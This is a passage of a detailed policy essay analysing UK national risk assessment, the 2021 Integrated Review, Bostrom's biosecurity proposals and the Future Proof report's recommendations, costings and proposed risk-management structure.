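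Hilton found signs of the same problem outside health. The Treasury had estimated a 4.5% likelihood of a financial crisis, at a cost of 63% of GDP, or about £1.2 trillion. The scenario in the 2020 Register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging. He also praised officials for publishing the estimate, because outsiders could not have criticised it otherwise. The same was true of the estimate of 100 deaths.

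The cap on the impact scale made the largest risks look smaller still. Hilton's table of the scale gives these bands:

| Score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | up to £10m |
| 2 | 9–40 | £10m–£100m |
| 3 | 41–200 | £100m–£1bn |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | £1bn–£10bn |
| 5 | over 1,000 | over £10bn |

Each cost band is ten times the one below it, but each band for deaths is only about five times the one below. If the scale continued past five in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored seven or eight for deaths. Because it stops at five, a disease that killed 1,500 people would get the same score as one that killed 820,000. The July 2020 evidence had put the top of the scale at deaths of about 1% of the population, or some 650,000 people. The later version is probably right, because officials gave the 200 deaths in their 2014 entry a score of three.

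### Outside challenge, and what happened after the assessment

Academic experts on risk told the researchers that nobody in government was listening to them, and some insiders agreed. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told Hilton and Baylon that the assessment relied too much on the intelligence machinery and too little on open sources. In 2019 a parliamentary research office had also reported a suspicion that departments exaggerated or played down risks to influence how those risks were prioritised.

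The official guide lists ten groups of expert reviewers for the NSRA, including an academic panel on international risks and specialists in economics and behaviour. The problem was that officials chose these advisers. Hargreaves conceded that people who convene committees may pick those they know or who share their views, and he called independent challenge probably his highest priority for the next round. Hilton and Baylon suggested having an independent body review the whole NSRA, as the Swiss government did when it sent its assessment to a research institute for a second opinion. The Commons evidence also recommended its authors' own two centres as sources of expertise. The authors had an interest in the proposal, but the government's 2012 Blackett Review had already stressed the need for external experts and a readiness to consider unlikely risks.

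The researchers' last criticism was of how departments used assessments. They said that nobody checked departments' plans centrally and that there was no pool of specialists to help write them. They praised the long, detailed influenza plan for its use of evidence, but it discussed hardly any ways of slowing transmission beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and did not consider lockdowns at all. The government had also relied on just-in-time contracts for protective equipment, which suppliers could not honour when every country wanted it at once. Hilton contrasted this with the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which lets officials adjust flood defences as sea levels rise.

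Hargreaves confirmed the main point, telling the Lords that the Secretariat's approach was "carrot rather than stick". The Commons Public Accounts Committee later asked for strong central leadership, accountability and oversight of risks that cross departments, as About Manchester reported. The researchers proposed an independent Chief Risk Officer, with a unit to help departments plan and hold ministers to account, and developed the idea further in *Future Proof*.

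### Was a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable?

Hargreaves's main defence was that officials had followed the experts. He said there was an "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza, and that no significant minority had been telling the government to worry about coronaviruses. He said everyone had expected diseases like SARS to burn themselves out, as they had before. Covid-19 fitted neither of the two entries, but the work on influenza still helped with emergency legislation, vaccine purchasing and managing deaths.

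Two expert witnesses to the Covid-19 Inquiry, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, said that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. The World Socialist Web Site (2024), a partisan outlet hostile to the government, quoted their view.

The Inquiry accepted part of this defence. Its 2024 report on preparedness agreed that experts across the Western world had ranked influenza as the greatest threat, and said that it still was. But the report found that SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus outbreak foreseeable, even at pandemic scale, and called the lack of any such scenario a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Secretariat. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The criticism of the missing scenario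 is consistent with what Whitworth and Hammer said, because writing a scenario for an unknown disease costs very little compared with preparing fully for one.

The Inquiry named five flaws in risk assessment. Officials had relied on a single pandemic scenario, planned to cope with a disease rather than stop it, neglected how one emergency sets off others, overlooked people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health, and failed to connect the assessment to a plan. The researchers had made the first and last of these points in 2020, and the second and third more briefly. They had said almost nothing about vulnerable people. They had also criticised the two-year horizon and the likelihood floor, which are not among the Inquiry's five flaws, though the Inquiry did want officials to give likelihood less weight.

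Others had criticised the system before the researchers did. In 2018 the academic David Blagden published *The flawed promise of National Security Risk Assessment*, which developed criticisms he had given to two parliamentary committees after the 2015 defence review. Sir Mark Walport, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to David Cameron in October 2013 that departments used the assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent risks. He raised this with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record. His successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, warned the Secretariat's director in July 2019 that the method did not capture how risks amplify each other. She agreed that this was worth exploring, but nothing had changed when the pandemic began. The government's own chief scientists had been making some of these criticisms for years,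 which makes the missing link between assessment and action the most serious fault that Hilton and his colleagues described.

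## The Integrated Review, September 2020 to March 2021

When Hilton, Ord and Belfield sent their criticisms to Parliament in July 2020, officials were already preparing the Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy. The review would set the UK's international aims for the next decade, and its remit included national resilience. It gave the researchers a chance to get extreme risk into a strategy that ministers expected every department to follow.

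### What the Review was

British governments have held a strategic review about every five years since 2010. Boris Johnson announced the Integrated Review on 26 February 2020 and promised that it would go further than its predecessors, as the historian Hew Strachan recounts in *Global Britain in a competitive age* (2021). John Bew, Johnson's foreign policy adviser, led the work with help from officials across Whitehall, according to *The Integrated Review* (2021), a blog post by the consultancy GK Strategy.

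The UK government's *Integrated Review: Call for Evidence* (2020) asked for outside advice and explained that the review team reported to the prime minister and the National Security Council, the committee where senior ministers decide security policy. The government had paused the review in April because of Covid-19 and restarted it in June. It published the call on 13 August and gave respondents four weeks, until 11 September, to reply.

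The call asked eight questions, covering the threats and opportunities facing the UK, the trends that would matter up to 2030, resilience, alliances, defence, the governance of security policy, the lessons of the past five years, and how government makes strategy. Officials listed trends such as competition between great powers, climate change, the loss of nature and new technology, but did not mention catastrophic risk. The third question, on how the UK could "maximise its resilience to natural hazards and malicious threats", was broad enough to cover it and best fitted the researchers' concerns.

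### Bostrom's six proposals

Nick Bostrom, the founder of FHI, submitted *Integrated Review* (2020) on 1 September. It urged the government to "give extreme risks the prominence they deserve", but its six proposals all concerned biological threats.

The first was for the NHS to introduce clinical metagenomics across the country within five years. Many tests look for one suspected germ, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Doctors therefore do not need to know what they are looking for, and might detect a new disease in its first few patients. They could also use the sequencing for everyday cases such as unexplained fevers, which would give hospitals a reason to keep the equipment running between pandemics.

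Bostrom also wanted a pandemic plan that officials could adapt to many kinds of biological threat, instead of plans for a single disease such as influenza. The plan would set out how to assess a new outbreak quickly and what would trigger a response. Officials would also list the factories, laboratories and other institutions that could change their work in an emergency.

His third proposal dealt with dual-use research, meaning work that could help an attacker or cause a serious laboratory accident. Laboratories would report accidents and near misses to a national register, as airlines do, with most attention to the two highest levels of biological containment. Funders and journals would adopt a "no-undercut" principle. If one funder rejected a project on security grounds, the others would agree not to fund it, and journals would do the same with papers. This would keep the least cautious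 funder from deciding whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead, but a single overcautious committee could then stop valuable research, a drawback that Bostrom did not discuss.

He proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council, fellowships to train new specialists, and a liaison officer like Edward You in the United States to bring biologists and security officials together. He thought a new National Institute for Biological Security might be the best body to carry out all his proposals.

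The fifth proposal was the most intrusive. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check each order against known dangerous pathogens, and the same rule would apply to imports. Bostrom also suggested that the UK "discreetly push" for a system in which a few licensed companies made all synthetic DNA and nobody could buy a machine to make their own, since customers with their own machines could avoid screening. The UK could not achieve much alone because researchers could order from abroad. Licensing would also give a handful of companies control over a basic laboratory supply.

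Finally, Bostrom asked the government to treat biological weapons as a threat as severe as nuclear weapons, and harder to contain in the long run. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, while running a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried to obtain such weapons. Bostrom wanted the UK to put as much diplomatic and security effort into stopping the spread of biological weapons as it did for nuclear weapons, and to raise the question of verification at the convention's 2021 review conference. He also recommended paying for exercises and extra staff at the convention's small support unit, and for better ways to identify who had engineered a pathogen.

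None of the six proposals included a cost estimate, and Bostrom seldom said which department should act. A biosecurity specialist would have found them clear enough, but an official preparing a bid to the Treasury would have needed much more. Mercer and Dannreuther had set up Alpenglow to fill this gap.

### Other contributions

More than 450 people and organisations replied to the call. In an annex to the Review, the UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), officials described the organisations by type, such as think tanks, universities and fire services, but didn't name them. They catalogued the replies and passed them to policymakers. They also talked to academics from more than 30 institutions and held online meetings with think tanks and "new research bodies", again without naming them. Alpenglow would have been an obvious candidate for such a meeting, but the annex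 doesn't show whether it, CSER or anyone else at FHI took part.

Bostrom's submission is public. CSER's submission about armed forces buying AI systems before they were safe is known through a summary in the centre's activity report for May to September 2020 (CSER 2020). According to the summary, CSER recommended better assessment of risk in defence procurement, and clear responsibility for errors so that senior officials would have a reason to prevent them. It also recommended procurement standards that could change as international rules on autonomous weapons developed.

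The last recommendation was for the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and the summary called the Review an "excellent opportunity" to bring the UK into line with its allies. This shows that CSER saw the Review as a way to change policy, but not that it sent the paper to Bew's team.

### Catastrophic risk and resilience in the published text

The government published the Review on 16 March 2021. It had four objectives: strength in science and technology, an open international order, security and defence, and resilience. Under resilience, the government promised to start work in 2021 on a "comprehensive national resilience strategy". The strategy would consider risks of every kind, "including low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", which was the closest the Review's resilience plans came to addressing existential risk.

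The UK government did not define the phrase, so it could meet the commitment by covering extreme risks in the Lords committee's loose sense, without addressing the risks Ord and Bostrom had in mind. Officials also did not explain how the commitment would fit with the NSRA's minimum likelihood threshold. To meet the commitment, they would have to lower the threshold or study the rarest events outside the NSRA.

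The Review's strongest language about the long-term future concerned the environment. Officials wrote that climate change and biodiversity loss could "if left unchecked threaten the future of humanity", and made them the UK's first international priority. Ord ranked climate change far below engineered pandemics and AI as a source of existential risk. The government could therefore agree that some dangers threatened humanity without agreeing with the researchers about which mattered most.

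Other parts of the resilience plan addressed complaints from 2020 more directly. Officials said they would consider slow-moving risks as well as sudden ones, and follow each risk from anticipation to recovery. The government also promised more equipment and skills useful in many kinds of emergency, which partly continued existing practice.

A review of the NSRA's method was already under way when the document came out, and officials said it would look at every aspect. The only topics they named were "interdependencies, cascading and compound risks", meaning how one emergency sets off another or makes it worse. The researchers had mentioned this only briefly in 2020. Their main objections could also fall under "every aspect", but the Review did not commit officials to acting on any of them.

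The Review mentioned red-teaming in a passage on the culture of the national security departments. Officials had used it while writing the Review to test their ideas from the point of view of allies and adversaries, and they wanted to develop it further to counter the "cognitive biases that affect decision-making". The researchers also wanted red teams to find disasters that the risk assessment had missed. An exercise in which officials play a hostile state may do little to help them imagine a laboratory accident.

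The spending annex gives some idea of priorities. It includes £9.3 million for the government's crisis suite and a new Situation Centre, which would give ministers live data in an emergency. The defence budget was to rise by more than £24 billion over four years. One would not expect a large budget for the resilience strategy, which did not yet exist. But the Situation Centre mainly helps a government see a crisis as it happens, and the researchers had asked for work that had to be done beforehand.

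### Biosecurity

In a footnote, the UK government defined biosecurity as protection from biological risks, whether they arise naturally, from a "less likely" accidental release from a laboratory, or from a deliberate attack. This definition covered all the biological risks that concerned FHI, but the actions that followed in the health chapter mostly addressed natural disease: vaccines for poorer countries, reform of the World Health Organization, surveillance of infections that pass from animals to people, and an aim to develop new vaccines within 100 days.

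Officials also promised to "review and reinforce the cross-government approach to biosecurity". They were already examining who in government should be responsible for it, and said the result would inform a possible new biosecurity strategy and changes to departments. Set beside Bostrom's six proposals, the Review looks like this:

| Bostrom's proposal | Related text in the Review |
|---|---|
| Metagenomic testing across the NHS | Better disease surveillance; help for other countries with genetic sequencing |
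| An adaptable pandemic plan | Scenario analysis, contingency planning and a review of medical stockpiles |
| A register of laboratory accidents and a "no-undercut" rule | Laboratory accidents included in the definition of biosecurity |
| A leadership council and a liaison officer | A review of who is responsible for biosecurity |
| Screening of DNA orders and control of machines | Export controls on dual-use technology that keep up with technical change |
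| Biological weapons treated as seriously as nuclear ones | Programmes to keep biological agents from terrorists |

Only the second proposal has a reasonably close match, and officials adopted just part of it. They planned to check that stocks of protective equipment met the planning assumptions in the 2020 National Risk Register, so the amount they bought would depend on the system of scenarios the researchers had criticised.

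The government treated nuclear weapons very differently. It raised the ceiling on the UK's nuclear stockpile to 260 warheads, having planned to reduce it to 180, and devoted a long passage to deterrence and arms control. Its spending on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats consisted of £22 million for running costs and £329 million of capital for nuclear detection. It wanted to strengthen treaty bodies, particularly those for chemical weapons and nuclear energy. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, which was partly why Bostrom had raised verification.

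In the Review, officials judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack somewhere by 2030. British intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 75%, though the Review may not have followed their scale. A small attack with a toxic chemical would fulfil the forecast, so a reader could not tell how probable officials thought an engineered pandemic was.

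### Artificial intelligence

The Review presented AI mainly as a source of national strength. A case study described a partnership of nearly £1 billion between government, industry and universities, fellowships to attract talent, and growing investment in defence and intelligence. Officials were reviewing the country's needs for the next decade to stay ahead of foreign competitors. They supported "ethical adoption" of the technology. Elsewhere, the Review mentioned guidance on using AI responsibly published by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The case study did not discuss accidents with advanced systems or the possibility of such systems pursuing goals their designers never intended.

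The government promised an AI strategy for the Ministry of Defence and a new centre to speed up the armed forces' use of AI. It wanted to deploy new capabilities "faster than our potential adversaries". In the summer of 2020, CSER had warned that the armed forces might buy AI systems before they were safe. Speed and safety are compatible if testing keeps pace, but the Review's passage on modernising the armed forces included no commitment on testing and did not address the definition of autonomous weapons.

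### Where the wording came from

The researchers put their criticisms of the risk system to Parliament in July 2020, and Bostrom wrote to the Review team in September, six months before publication. Both were early enough to have influenced the Review, but there is no proof that either did, and most of the relevant passages have an earlier or better documented source inside government or Parliament.

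The idea behind the "catastrophic-impact" phrase dates back to at least 2012, when the Government Office for Science published the Blackett Review, whose full title included the words "High Impact Low Probability Risks". The researchers themselves had cited it. The NSRA passage also has a plausible source within government. In July 2019 Sir Patrick Vallance had warned about risks that amplify each other, almost exactly the topic the Integrated Review named. In the passage on red-teaming, officials said that their wider work on culture had drawn on the Butler and Chilcot reports, two inquiries connected with the Iraq war, and on a review of the Windrush scandal.

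In biosecurity, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a committee of MPs and peers, has the strongest competing claim to influence on the Review. Ord and colleagues reported that in December 2020 it called for the government to "plan for unexpected futures" and for a national centre for biosecurity. The government replied in March 2021, the month of the Review. It did not accept the proposal for a centre, but it recognised the need for an enduring approach to biological security and said it was urgently working out who should be responsible. The Review contains much the same promise, and its annex says that officials made "extensive use" of reports by parliamentary committees. No similar statement connects the Review to FHI or CSER.

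Officials also already knew about accidental and deliberate threats when Bostrom asked for greater priority for them. *Future Proof* cites the government's own Biological Security Strategy of 2018 as evidence that the UK was vulnerable to such threats.

The committee may have passed on some of the researchers' ideas. One of its members, Baroness Neville-Jones, had spoken to Hilton and Baylon for their 2020 paper, and she later endorsed *Future Proof*. However, as a former security minister, she would have known that pandemics mattered without the researchers telling her.

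The annex's lack of information about respondents is only weak evidence about whether they influenced the Review. The government named some outside influences, such as the Dasgupta Review on the economics of biodiversity and the Mackey Review of organised crime, but ministers had commissioned those studies. It may well not have mentioned a think tank or an academic whose paper had changed an official's mind. On this evidence, the researchers' influence on the Review is possible but unproven, and Bostrom's submission left little visible trace.

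### The researchers' verdict

Three months later, in *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues responded warmly to the Review, but with reservations. They thought it left "readers in no doubt" that resilience had become a top national priority. They welcomed the promised strategy, the review of the NSRA and a new system for checking whether departments carried out their plans. They also praised the wording on catastrophic events, but did not claim to have prompted it.

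The summary in *Future Proof* made the government's commitments sound firmer than they were. The government had written that natural hazards "and other risks" could do as much damage as security threats, and *Future Proof* changed this to "other extreme risks". It said catastrophic events were at the heart of the resilience plans, but they were the last item in a list. The government had promised to start developing a resilience strategy in 2021, but *Future Proof* quoted it as committing to develop one that year. Officials eventually published a Resilience Framework in December 2022.

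Generous paraphrase may have been sensible advocacy, since praising a minister for a strong promise makes it harder to weaken it later. But it also makes *Future Proof* a poor guide to what the government had agreed to. Strachan, who had no such campaign to advance, judged the Review "light on specific policies and their delivery" in his article *Global Britain in a competitive age*.

Ord and colleagues called the Review "surprisingly light" on AI, although they noted that it pointed to significant activity ahead. Their criticism is fair if they meant the risks of AI, because the Review discussed the technology's benefits at some length. CLTR raised its concerns again in late 2022, when the government was updating the Review.

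Their strongest criticism was that the Review barely mentioned laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks with biological weapons while giving so much space to nuclear weapons, which they found "both striking and disappointing". They expected disasters caused by people to be a greater threat this century than natural pandemics. The complaint about accidents is well founded, since the Review's definition of biosecurity mentioned them only to call them less likely. The complaint about weapons is a little harsh, because officials had included biological agents in their forecast of a terrorist attack and in their programmes against proliferation. But those passages proposed nothing close to the effort Bostrom had asked for.

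Ord and colleagues also favoured a ten-year strategy based on public consultation, and wanted the law to require one from every new government. Each government would have to explain how it planned to build resilience to extreme risks, then report on progress every year to a select committee, with a named minister in charge. The Review's record partly supported the proposal, since it had produced a public commitment on catastrophic events that researchers could hold ministers to. But its consultation had lasted four weeks, and nobody outside government could tell what difference the 450 replies had made.

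## The Future Proof report and its plan for managing risk, 2021

Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, eleven weeks after the Integrated Review. Ministers had promised a resilience strategy, an AI strategy and a new review of biosecurity, but had not published any of them. The Treasury was also preparing a Comprehensive Spending Review, which would set departments' budgets for several years. *Future Proof* was written for the officials doing this work. It listed 19 things the government could do within a year and estimated the cost of ten of them.

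### The case for acting in 2021

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther led the work. Specialists contributed the sections on their fields: Nelson, Lewis and Millett on biosecurity; Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung on AI; Hilton on risk management; and Belfield on research.

Ord and colleagues argued that the chance to act would not last. After the Second World War the UK founded the NHS and helped to found the United Nations, and they thought Covid-19 had made people willing to accept change on a similar scale. They compared this willingness to immunity after an infection, which fades. Their programme was less ambitious than the comparison with 1945 suggests, consisting mostly of small offices, new rules and modest research budgets. But they had reason to worry that attention would fade. Governments often tighten financial regulation after a crisis and loosen it before the next one, and the ministerial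 committee that oversaw UK emergency planning had stopped meeting three years before Covid-19.

Future Proof covers AI and biosecurity in detail and leaves out climate change and nuclear weapons, which the authors called perhaps the best-known extreme risks. They chose AI and biosecurity because policymakers paid them much less attention. Ord also thought them far more dangerous, and had put the chance of existential catastrophe over the century at about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. The argument from neglect didn't depend on his figures, but it was harder to make for biosecurity during a pandemic, so the authors made the narrower claim that officials were neglecting laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

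They also gave each area a colour for how much attention the government was paying to it: green for extensive policy focus, amber for some attention and red for almost none. The authors published no scoring method, so the colours are their judgement. Biosecurity got the worst rating. The colours measure attention rather than danger or money, and research got the best rating although the authors thought it badly underfunded.

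| Recommendation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| **Biosecurity (amber/red)** | |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | £1m |
| A prize for clinical metagenomics | £3m, once |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1m |
| Screening of DNA orders and regulation of DNA synthesis machines | not given |
| **Artificial intelligence (amber)** | |
| Tracking of progress in AI | £0.6m |
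| More AI experts in government | £1.5m |
| No AI in nuclear command systems | not given |
| Stress-testing of computer and AI systems | £0.2m |
| A new definition of lethal autonomous weapons | not given |
| **Risk management (amber)** | |
| A better NSRA, three lines of defence and a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3m |
| Leadership on extreme risks abroad | not given |
| A standing red team | £0.8m |
| A lower discount rate in the Treasury's Green Book | not given |
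| A Defence Software Safety Authority | £5m |
| A study of the electricity grid | not given |
| **Research (green/amber)** | |
| Free computing for AI safety and socially useful AI | £35m |
| AI safety research | not given |
| Biosecurity research | not given |
| Long-term forecasting and planning | not given |

Seven public figures endorsed the report, including Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative cabinet minister, and Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission. Two of them, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, were attached to CSER.

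The Future of Humanity Institute's press release opened with disease warfare, leaks from high-security laboratories and the misuse of AI. Its list of key recommendations began with more caution over "gain of function" research, which aims to make pathogens more virulent or lethal. This is not one of the 19 recommendations in Future Proof, which mentions it only in passing in the section on research. But the theory that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory was gaining support that spring, so the topic was likely to interest journalists.

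Two early articles were friendly. Tom Chivers (2021), a science writer who had written a book partly about existential risk, praised the report on the website UnHerd. His main reservation was that it could have done more to bring Britain's expertise on the subject into government. *The world needs a chief risk officer*, published by the American news outlet Axios in the same week as the report, called the report required reading for leaders around the world and picked out the Chief Risk Officer as its most important idea. Neither Chivers nor Axios asked for evidence that the proposals would work. Mercer, Dannreuther and Lewis also discussed the report on a podcast, *Future proof how to save the world from catastrophic risks*, hosted by Matt Clifford, an investor who became chair of the government's new research agency, ARIA, in 2022.

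### What the programme would cost

The costed items come to £53.4 million a year, plus a one-off £3 million for the prize. Computing for AI researchers accounts for £35 million of the yearly total, or about two-thirds. The remaining £18.4 million covers all the other costed items, including the whole reform of risk management.

To show that this was good value, Ord and colleagues compared it with the cost of Covid-19. Between March and November 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, raised its forecast of the 2020–21 deficit from £55 billion to £394 billion. They took the £339 billion difference as the cost of the pandemic so far. On that basis, spending £53.4 million pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an event by about 1 in 6,350, for example from 1% to 0.984%. Chivers made a similar comparison, with less than £50 million a year against £300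 billion, and called the programme a worthwhile bet.

The £339 billion figure measures government borrowing. It leaves out deaths, illness, lost schooling and most private losses, so in those respects it is too low. It also includes payments to furloughed workers, which moved money from taxpayers to households and were not a loss to the country as a whole.

*Future Proof* gives no price for nine of its 19 recommendations, including AI safety research and biosecurity research, which could cost more than everything else together. No working was published for the £35 million for computing either. Ord's *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021), a working paper for FHI, gives detailed costings for many of the other items but leaves the computing to be costed later.

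The working paper also shows that the total of £53.4 million probably counts about £4 million twice. Ord's £8.26 million for risk management consists of £4.12 million for staff and a £4.14 million fund for the Chief Risk Officer's first projects. Nearly all of that fund would pay for items that *Future Proof* budgets for separately, such as the red team, the AI experts and the biosecurity liaison officer. Without the duplicates, the total is about £49.4 million, which would fit Chivers's "less than £50 million". Nobody explained why Ord budgeted £538,000 a year for six staff at the Defence Software Safety Authority, while *Future Proof* proposed £5 million for it.

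Correcting these figures changes the threshold only slightly, to about 1 in 6,900. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the 19 recommendations as one programme against one kind of disaster. The £35 million of computing for AI researchers would do little to prevent a pandemic. Excluding it lowers the threshold to about 1 in 18,400, but that spending must then be justified separately by the risk of AI disasters, whose cost and likelihood are much harder to estimate.

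Much of the remaining money would also make a pandemic less damaging rather than less likely, because most outbreaks begin abroad. If a Covid-sized pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year, and the £53.4 million did not change that chance, the spending would have to reduce the damage by about £5.3 billion, or 1.6%, to break even. Better tests in the first weeks might well achieve that. But the same calculation would seem to justify almost any cheap pandemic programme, and the Treasury could not fund all of them. The comparison with Covid-19 shows that the government could afford to try these ideas, but it is weak evidence for choosing them over other ways to spend £50 million on preparedness.

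### The three lines of defence

Large companies, especially banks, often manage risk through "three lines of defence". Managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate department oversees how they handle them, and auditors check both. Ord proposed the same arrangement for extreme risks in government, with eight Risk Ownership Units inside departments, an Office of Risk Management to oversee them, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute to audit the system and advise on it.

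The units would do the daily work. Ord suggested a home, a staff and a budget for each:

| Risk Ownership Unit | Suggested home | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or its new public health institute | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
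| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electricity grid | Business department or Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2 | £182,000 |
| Research on extreme risks | UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Management of extreme risks | Civil Contingencies Secretariat or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International work | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

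*Future Proof* left out climate change, but Ord's plan included a climate unit, which would concentrate on the roughly 5% chance that temperatures rise by more than six degrees. No unit focused mainly on nuclear war. Ministers would remain accountable for the risks assigned to their departments, and Ord wanted each unit to belong fully to its department so that colleagues did not see it as part of the centre of government.

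The Office of Risk Management would have 11 staff and cost £999,000 a year. Its head, the Chief Risk Officer, would be the one person accountable for risk management across government. The officer could assign a risk to a minister, hold that minister to account for the plan to manage it, and check whether the plan was good enough. The Office would also train civil servants and help departments write their plans. Ideally it would grow out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

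The Office would regularly assess vulnerability. Officials would rate how well existing defences would hold, how fast a disaster would develop and how far its causes lay outside British control, and would use these ratings alongside likelihood. This was a good answer to Hilton's complaint that the scores for very rare events rested on guesses. Officials cannot know how likely an engineered pandemic is, but they can find out how many days it would take to design a test for an unknown virus. A poor vulnerability rating would be a reason to act even while experts disagreed about the odds.

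The National Extreme Risks Institute would have 13 staff, six of them experts on particular risks, and cost £1.02 million a year. It would make its own assessments of extreme risks, examine departments that caused concern, and publish a report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review. It would also point out risks that no secretary of state clearly owned. Parliament would hold it to account, its experts would have security clearance, and ideally an endowment would protect it from spending cuts. Ord and colleagues compared it to the Swiss system of outside review that Hilton and Baylon had praised in 2020.

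An Oversight Committee would connect the three parts. The Chief Risk Officer would report to both the committee's chair and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, just as a company's risk officer may report to both a board committee and the chief executive.

The structure would employ 48 people, equal to about a third of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's core staff in 2020. Ord called his £8.26 million plan an "MVP", or minimum viable product, a software term for the smallest version that works. He probably underestimated staff costs slightly, because he assumed that employers would pay 2.32% of salary into pensions. That is the rate at which civil servants build up their pensions, and departments were paying more than a quarter of salary. Correcting this would add about half a million pounds a year for the civil servants alone.

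### Silos, ministers and independence

*Future Proof* anticipated the criticism that a new office with its own units and institute would become a silo, working apart from everyone else. It replied that the problem was more a lack of accountability than a lack of coordination. Without a Chief Risk Officer, nobody was responsible for risk as a whole, so urgent business pushed it aside, and without outside checks, nobody made departments plan. The Oversight Committee would handle coordination.

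The diagnosis fits what Hargreaves told the Lords about relying on the carrot rather than the stick, but it only partly answers the worry about silos. If a department has a two-person unit for extreme risks, its other staff may leave the subject to that unit. Only the people who ran the health department's main pandemic plans could have corrected its reliance on influenza, and they might have paid little attention to a small unit elsewhere in the department.

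Ord and colleagues offered a lighter option, in which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, would take on the Institute's auditing. They thought it would lack expertise on extreme risks. That could be fixed cheaply, since Ord put the cost of the Institute's six experts at about £474,000 a year. The Audit Office was already independent of ministers and used to examining departments. This option would have been easier for a cautious government to choose, though the Audit Office would probably have been a less persistent source of new ideas than the Institute.

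The powers of the Chief Risk Officer are the hardest part of the plan to defend. In a company, a risk officer's authority comes from the chief executive and the board, who can overrule any manager. A British minister answers to the prime minister and Parliament, and an official cannot discipline one. Ord recognised this difficulty and wrote that the officer would need to be very senior, with "strong and vocal support" from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, and independent enough for the Office to be a public body outside any department. That independence would be hard to reconcile with the Office growing out of a Cabinet Office secretariat. The officer's power would also depend on political support, which the authors expected to fade once memories of Covid-19 did.

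The model also had a poor record in banking, which weakened the case for adopting it as standard industry practice. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that three lines of defence had given British banks a misplaced sense of security and diluted accountability, because risk officers and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Ord's insistence on seniority was aimed at this weakness, but neither he nor *Future Proof* discussed the commission's findings.

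The Institute's independence would also have been doubtful. It would advise the government and then audit the results, so it would sometimes be checking its own advice. The Chief Risk Officer would be responsible for carrying out the Institute's recommendations and would report to a committee that the Institute's head might chair. *Future Proof* allowed for a parliamentarian to chair the committee instead, which would have been better.

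Funding made the problem more serious. Ord's *Three lines of defence*, sent to the Lords committee on 27 January 2021, set out an earlier version of the idea, with a Deputy National Security Adviser for Extreme Risks in place of the Chief Risk Officer. It reported that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, more than the whole structure would cost to run for a year, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. The donations would have lowered the cost to a Treasury short of money, but people from one small field would have proposed an official watchdog, helped to staff it and found donors to fund it. The published working paper does not mention the philanthropists or the 20 experts, but it keeps the Institute's right to raise its own money and a full-time head of fundraising.

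By the end of 2022 the government had created neither a Chief Risk Officer nor the Institute, for reasons best explained alongside the Resilience Framework.

### Red teams, discounting and the grid

The red team would run frequent exercises on disasters such as a major cyber attack, the loss of a cloud-computing provider, or a long period without the internet. Ord's paper proposed a cyber-security team of six with £250,000 for contractors. *Future Proof* widened the team's work to include the release of a virus from a laboratory, and cited a review of the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, in which the virus escaped from a research site in Surrey.

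Ord and colleagues acknowledged that a red team working on biology might discover a weakness that would be dangerous to publish, and that a team unfamiliar with the institution it was testing could give everyone false confidence. They also wanted the team to carry out the recommendations from its exercises, which seems a mistake, since it would then have an interest in reporting success.

The government had already promised more red-teaming in the Integrated Review, as *Future Proof* acknowledged. *Future Proof* added a request for a permanent team with its own budget. The government had announced no such team by the end of 2022, though it might not have announced one that worked on classified scenarios.

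The Green Book is the Treasury's guide to deciding whether a project is worth its cost. It tells officials to reduce the value of future costs and benefits by 3.5% for each year of delay. At that rate, preventing a £1 billion loss in 100 years' time is worth about £32 million today (£1 billion ÷ 1.035¹⁰⁰). The Treasury already used progressively lower rates for years beyond the 30th, which raises the figure to about £51 million. An official would still reject a project that cost £60 million now and was certain to prevent a £1 billion disaster a century later.

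Ord and colleagues wanted the discount rate to fall faster over time and the Treasury to set "pure time preference" to zero. This is the part of the rate that makes a benefit count for less only because it comes later. Philosophers have long objected to it, since a death in 2121 is as bad for the person who dies as a death in 2021. But it accounted for only half a percentage point of the rate. Removing it would raise the present value of the £1 billion loss, but only to roughly £80 million.

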